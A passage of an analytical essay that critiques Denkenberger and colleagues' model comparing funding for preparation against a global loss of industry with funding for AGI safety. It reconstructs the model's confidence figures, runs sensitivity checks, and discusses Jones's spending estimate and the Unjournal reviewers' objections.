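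It is one person's opinion, and people who choose to work on AI safety probably worry about AI more than most. But the same is true of the existential risk researchers whose views went into the original model. A reader who takes the recent estimates seriously should probably at least double the model's probability.

How much more a dollar achieves at a higher probability of AI catastrophe depends on why the probability is higher. If people think AI is more dangerous because safety has turned out to be harder than expected, the 3% for doubling the work should fall as the probability rises. If they only think AGI will arrive sooner, new researchers will have less time to recruit others, and the 2.3 should fall instead.

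### How much to spend in total

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones instead starts from the amounts people already pay to avoid dying. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. Jones also notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

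Jones then models how much a society should spend when it doesn't know how well the spending will work. Under most of the assumptions he tries, it should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even if it gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, that is around $300 billion a year, or 100 times the $3 billion that Denkenberger and colleagues expect the AGI safety field to receive in total.

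The AGI submodel gives a similar impression when it counts only people alive today. Assuming that an AI catastrophe would kill nine billion people, Denkenberger et al. estimate that AGI safety saves a life for between $16 and $12,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is over 800 times the cost even at the top of that range.

Jones's result is compatible with a finding that preparation is the better use of the next dollar. He asks how much society should spend on AI risk, while Denkenberger and colleagues ask where a donor should put a little more money, given what others will spend. A society could be spending far too little on AI safety and still have better opportunities in a field that has received almost nothing. If governments followed Jones's advice and spent billions more, each further dollar for AGI safety would achieve less because of diminishing returns, so preparation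 would more easily be the better use of a donor's money.

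## What the model found and how well the result holds

Denkenberger and colleagues report each result as a ratio of means and as a confidence. A ratio above 1 or a confidence above 50% favours preparation over AGI safety.

| Dollar spent on preparation | Model 1: ratio of means | Model 1: confidence | Model 2: ratio of means | Model 2: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (the next dollar now) | 5,000 | 99+% | 20 | 99% |
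| Average over the budget | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Last | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

The paper is inconsistent about the budget. The text uses $30 million for Model 1 and $50 million for Model 2, while the table of results gives about $40 million for both. ALLFED also understates its own result in its website's summary of the paper. It gives 50–88% as the probability that an average of $40 million does more good on preparation than on AGI safety, but those figures are for the last dollar. The figures for the average dollar are 76% and 95%.

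### What diminishing returns contribute

The three rows differ only because returns are assumed to be logarithmic. In Model 1, this makes the first dollar worth about 50 times the average dollar and the last about a sixth of the average. For Model 2's larger budget, the paper puts the first dollar at 70 times the average (an exact calculation gives 80) and the last again at about a sixth.

The same curve implies a point at which a donor should stop funding preparation. The ratio of means is inversely proportional to total spending, so Model 2's ratio falls from 20 at $100,000 to 1 at about $2 million, while Model 1's reaches 1 at about $500 million. A donor who goes by the means would therefore fund only a small part of the proposed package under Model 2, which uses Sandberg's inputs, but would fund the equivalent of many whole packages under Model 1.

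### Rebuilding the confidences

The published percentiles are enough to reconstruct the confidences approximately, which makes it possible to test changes that the authors did not try. The paper gives these 5th and 95th percentiles for the share of humanity's potential gained per dollar:

- Preparation, average dollar, Model 1: 4 × 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻⁹
- Preparation, average dollar, Model 2: 1 × 10⁻¹³ to 8 × 10⁻¹²
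- AGI safety, next dollar: 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 5 × 10⁻¹²

Suppose each is lognormal. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so the spread of each quantity on a logarithmic scale is σ = ln(p95/p5)/3.29. Then

confidence = Φ(difference of log medians ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For the average dollar in Model 2, the medians are 8.9 × 10⁻¹³ and 2 × 10⁻¹³, and the log of their ratio is 1.50. The spreads are 1.33 and 1.96, which combine to 2.37. Preparation is therefore ahead by 0.63 standard deviations, which gives 74%, against the published 76%. For the first and last dollars, the median moves up or down by the factors above.

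The last two columns raise the probability of an AI catastrophe and leave everything else alone. All columns except "Published" are reconstructions.

| | Published | Reconstructed | AI probability doubled | AI probability × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, first dollar | 99+% | 99.7% | 99% | 99% |
| Model 1, average | 95% | 94% | 91% | 86% |
| Model 1, last dollar | 88% | 84% | 79% | 70% |
| Model 2, first dollar | 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
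| Model 2, average | 76% | 74% | 63% | 48% |
| Model 2, last dollar | 50% | 45% | 34% | 21% |

The inherited AI probability matters little for the first dollar. Even if it is five times higher, somewhere between 20% and 30%, preparation is still better than AGI safety funding in 96% of runs on the less favourable inputs. The increase matters a good deal for whether to fund the whole package on Sandberg's inputs, where the average dollar spent on preparation goes from fairly clearly better to about equally likely to be better or worse.

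Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people have paid for research into less industrial farming, and that a project called Open Source Ecology has published blueprints for building essential machines from scratch. They think this work could amount to tens of millions of dollars that preparation would otherwise have needed. They count it as relevant only to the last dollar, because the cheapest steps, such as distributing existing instructions, remain undone. The $100,000 already spent matters more for the first dollar.

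That is a fair reason to think the first few dollars are valuable, but it covers only a handful of cheap steps and doesn't establish a factor of 70. If $20 million of the related work counts as money already spent, and the new budget still achieves the same total benefit, Model 2's first dollar is worth only about twice the average. The model's confidence then drops from 99% to about 82%, or to about 60% with the fivefold AI probability as well. Model 1's confidence stays higher, at about 95% and 89% in the same two cases.

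Short AGI timelines also weaken the case for preparation. If AGI arrived in five years, Sandberg's 20 years of benefit would shrink to a quarter. In the reconstruction, this change alone lowers confidence under Model 2 to about 97% for the first dollar, 52% for the average and 24% for the last. If the AI probability is also five times higher, confidence falls to 88% for the first dollar and 26% for the average. These figures probably understate the case for preparation a little, because early AGI would also leave new safety researchers less time to achieve anything.

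### How Model 2 can favour both

In Model 2, the average dollar spent on preparation does more good than the average dollar spent on AGI safety in 76% of runs, but its mean benefit is a fifth as large. Both can be true because the 76% confidence measures how often preparation wins, not by how much. For example, if one option always yields 1, and another yields 0 with 75% probability and 20 with 25% probability, the first wins 75% of the time but has a fifth of the mean.

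Denkenberger and colleagues attribute the split to the smaller variance of Model 2's estimate, but this explains only part of it. Two lognormal distributions with the published percentiles would have a ratio of means of about 1.6, in favour of preparation. A ratio of 0.2 requires a far higher mean for AGI safety than a lognormal would allow, which again suggests that the few enormous draws in the AGI submodel are responsible. If those draws are an artefact of how the model treats the number of researchers, the published ratios are too low by a factor of eight to ten in both models, and Model 2's stopping point moves from $2 million to nearly $20 million.

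The authors consider the confidence levels more robust than the ratios, and for this reason they are probably right. However, someone who wants to do the most good on average needs the mean values. On Sandberg's inputs, a donor who treated the extreme draws as a small but real chance that safety work is extraordinarily effective should prefer AGI safety once the cheapest preparations are funded.

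### The robustness test

To see which inputs matter most, the authors measured how closely each input's rank across the runs followed the rank of the result. In Model 1 the most influential input was the long-term damage from a 10% loss of industry, a number that came from a survey about food shortfalls. The damage from a global loss was a close second. In Model 2 the most influential input was the cost.

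The authors then moved inputs to the end of their range that was worse for preparation, until the first dollar's ratio of means fell below 1. In Model 1, this took seven inputs and brought the ratio to 0.72. In Model 2, it took four and brought the ratio to 0.64. They conclude that the case for spending a significant amount now is "quite robust".

The entry for Model 2's cost looks wrong. It is $5 million, the low end of Sandberg's range, but the pessimistic end is $150 million. The other three changes cut the years of effect from 20 to 5, the yearly probability from 0.09% to 0.05%, and the share of loss prevented from 3% to 1%. Together they divide the benefit by about 20, which alone brings a ratio of 20 down to about 1. Adding a pessimistic cost should have given a ratio well below 0.64. Whether the $5 million is a misprint or the figure actually used, three pessimistic inputs, rather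 than four, are roughly enough to cancel preparation's advantage in Model 2.

The sampling treats errors in the inputs as independent, so it may understate the chance that three or four inputs are at their pessimistic ends together. One person chose all of Model 2's inputs, and someone who is too optimistic about one part of a plan is often too optimistic about the others. The test also did not change the AGI submodel.

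The authors did not run the test on the confidences, but they write that for both models, fewer pessimistic inputs would be needed to push the confidence below 50%. For Model 2 they may have meant "more", since they introduce the sentence with "conversely". In the reconstruction, setting all five of Sandberg's main inputs for a global loss to their worst ends still leaves the median first dollar worth about three times the median for AGI safety. This result is more robust than the paper suggests, but nearly all of that robustness comes from the factor of 70. With the same inputs, the average dollar would be worth about 4% as much as AGI safety.

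### Objections to the draft

An EA Forum reader commented that the confidence claim in the draft by Denkenberger and colleagues was crazy. An author explained that the software had rounded up to 100% and offered "99–99+%" instead. The reader replied that the original range was fine if it was clearly a model's output and not the authors' considered belief.

If there is a one in five chance that the model is so badly wrong that its answer is no better than a coin flip, a confidence of 99% falls to 89%. The difference between 99% and 99.9% in the model's output then hardly matters. A reader would learn more from an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong, which the authors don't give.

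The reader who wondered whether losing industry might improve the future thought the authors should have made a simpler argument, which Denkenberger liked. If people are willing to spend $3 billion on AI safety, they must value the world at $3 billion or more. Anything with a 1% chance of saving the world is then worth at least $30 million, so preparation for other catastrophes should get about 1% of the AI safety budget.

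It doesn't need the AGI submodel, but it does need the 1% figure, and the two models disagree about that. With mean inputs, the whole package saves about 1.6% of humanity's potential in Model 1 and about 0.004% in Sandberg's Model 2. If the world is valued at $3 billion, Sandberg's figure would justify spending a little over $100,000. Donors presumably value the world at far more than $3 billion, since that amount buys only a partial reduction in AI risk. But how much more depends on how well AI safety spending works, so the reader still needs the calculation they wanted to avoid.

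### The companion paper and its reviewers

The 2022 companion paper compares AGI safety with resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption. Denkenberger and colleagues found that the 100 millionth dollar spent on these foods does more good than spending on AGI safety in about 84% of runs with inputs partly from a survey, and in 93% of runs with Sandberg's inputs. For the next dollar spent, the figures were 98% and 99%. The agreement with the 2021 paper is weak confirmation, because the two papers use mostly the same methods and their AGI submodels have the same origin.

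In the companion paper, Denkenberger and colleagues report that Sandberg puts the long-term damage from a full-scale nuclear war at 5–10%, the same as for a global loss of industry. But he expects food preparation to prevent 10–50% of the damage from nuclear war, and preparation for a loss of industry to prevent only 1–5% of the damage from that loss. He seems to doubt that plans would work without electricity and communications, rather than to doubt preparation in general.

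Nobody seems to have published a critique of the 2021 paper, apart from the comments on the draft. The nearest thing is three evaluations of the companion paper, released in 2023 by The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. david_reinstein (2023), in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, introduced the reviewers as Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst; Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgement; and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist. They rated the companion paper 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Janzwood disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had sat on his doctoral committee.

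Bates's main complaint applies equally to the 2021 paper. He thought Denkenberger and colleagues should have compared their proposal with doing nothing, because a mediocre proposal can look excellent beside a poor estimate for AI safety. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) suggested another comparison, with the least effective grant that the large funder Open Philanthropy would still make, at $200 trillion per world saved.

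That works out at 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of humanity's potential per dollar. In the 2021 paper's Model 2, the median estimate for the last dollar spent on preparation is about 30 times higher, which favors preparation. However, the AGI submodel's median is 40 times higher than the same benchmark. Either the submodel overestimates the value of AGI safety funding, or the funder's estimate is much more conservative than both halves of the model. In the second case, preparation's lead over the benchmark is weak evidence in its favor. This supports Bates's further point that the authors should have checked whether their AI estimate resembles the reasoning of the people who fund AI safety.

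Several of the other criticisms carry over too:

- **Returns to spending.** Bates was surprised that the authors had not tested other curves. If the money buys an invention, he argued, the first dollar achieves nothing until the rest arrives. The authors replied that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success. The reply is stronger for loss of industry, where a few printed instructions are useful by themselves, but a radio network needs both transmitters and receivers.
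- **Pessimistic ends.** Bates called the count of inputs needed to reverse the result clever, but thought it hid uncertainty, since the true value of an input could lie outside its stated range. Sandberg's narrow range for a global loss of industry is an obvious candidate.
- **One expert.** He described Sandberg's version as a survey with one respondent, who was also a co-author. The authors replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs.
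- **Cost.** He found it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The authors agreed that their cost was probably too low. Model 1 in the 2021 paper has the same 40% for $30 million. If the true cost were ten times higher, the reconstructed confidence for its average dollar would fall from 94% to 80%, though the first dollar would lose only about 30% of its value.
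- **Discounting.** Neither paper discounts future benefits, and the authors accepted this as a subject for future work. It probably matters less for a comparison, because discounting the far future shrinks both sides.
- **Structure.** Hanea noted that nobody had tested a differently built model, and asked whether the two risks were really independent. The authors acknowledged many possible links. The 2021 paper contains one itself, the deliberate shutdown of electricity to stop an AGI.

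Janzwood worried that a policymaker who reads "84% confidence" may assume that the figure comes from historical frequencies, so he suggested adding verbal terms such as "high confidence". This would have a drawback for the 2021 paper, because "extremely confident" makes the dependence on $100,000 even harder to see than "99%" does.

Some of the criticism concerns only food. Bates argued that if resilient foods were cheap enough to help the poor in a shortage, companies would have a reason to develop them without donations. This argument has little force against plans to relocate city dwellers, which no company could sell. He also questioned whether food distribution would survive a nuclear war, but that hardly applies to the 2021 paper, whose authors assume that transport largely fails.

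### What the authors recommend

Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on the companion paper alone. The authors replied that they had not meant to encourage this. They chose AGI safety as the comparison to attract more money to resilient foods. The 2021 paper likewise asks for more funding for both causes, and its authors still rank AGI as the more important risk.

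The paper is less careful about the present generation. Its conclusion states that both causes save lives more cheaply than global poverty programmes, but the authors never calculated this for loss of industry. Earlier, they infer that preparation would probably be competitive and leave the estimate to future work.

They also recommend spending most of the roughly $40 million within a few years, since a catastrophe could come at any time and existing experts, such as those in shortwave radio, could start quickly. Model 1 supports this, but Model 2's ratio of means does not, because on Model 2's inputs the later millions do more good in AGI safety. Their suggestion to use some of the early money to find out whether the rest is worth spending fits both models better. A trial of the instructions on people who have never farmed would test the share of the loss that preparation would prevent,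 which is the input on which Sandberg and the conference audience differ most.
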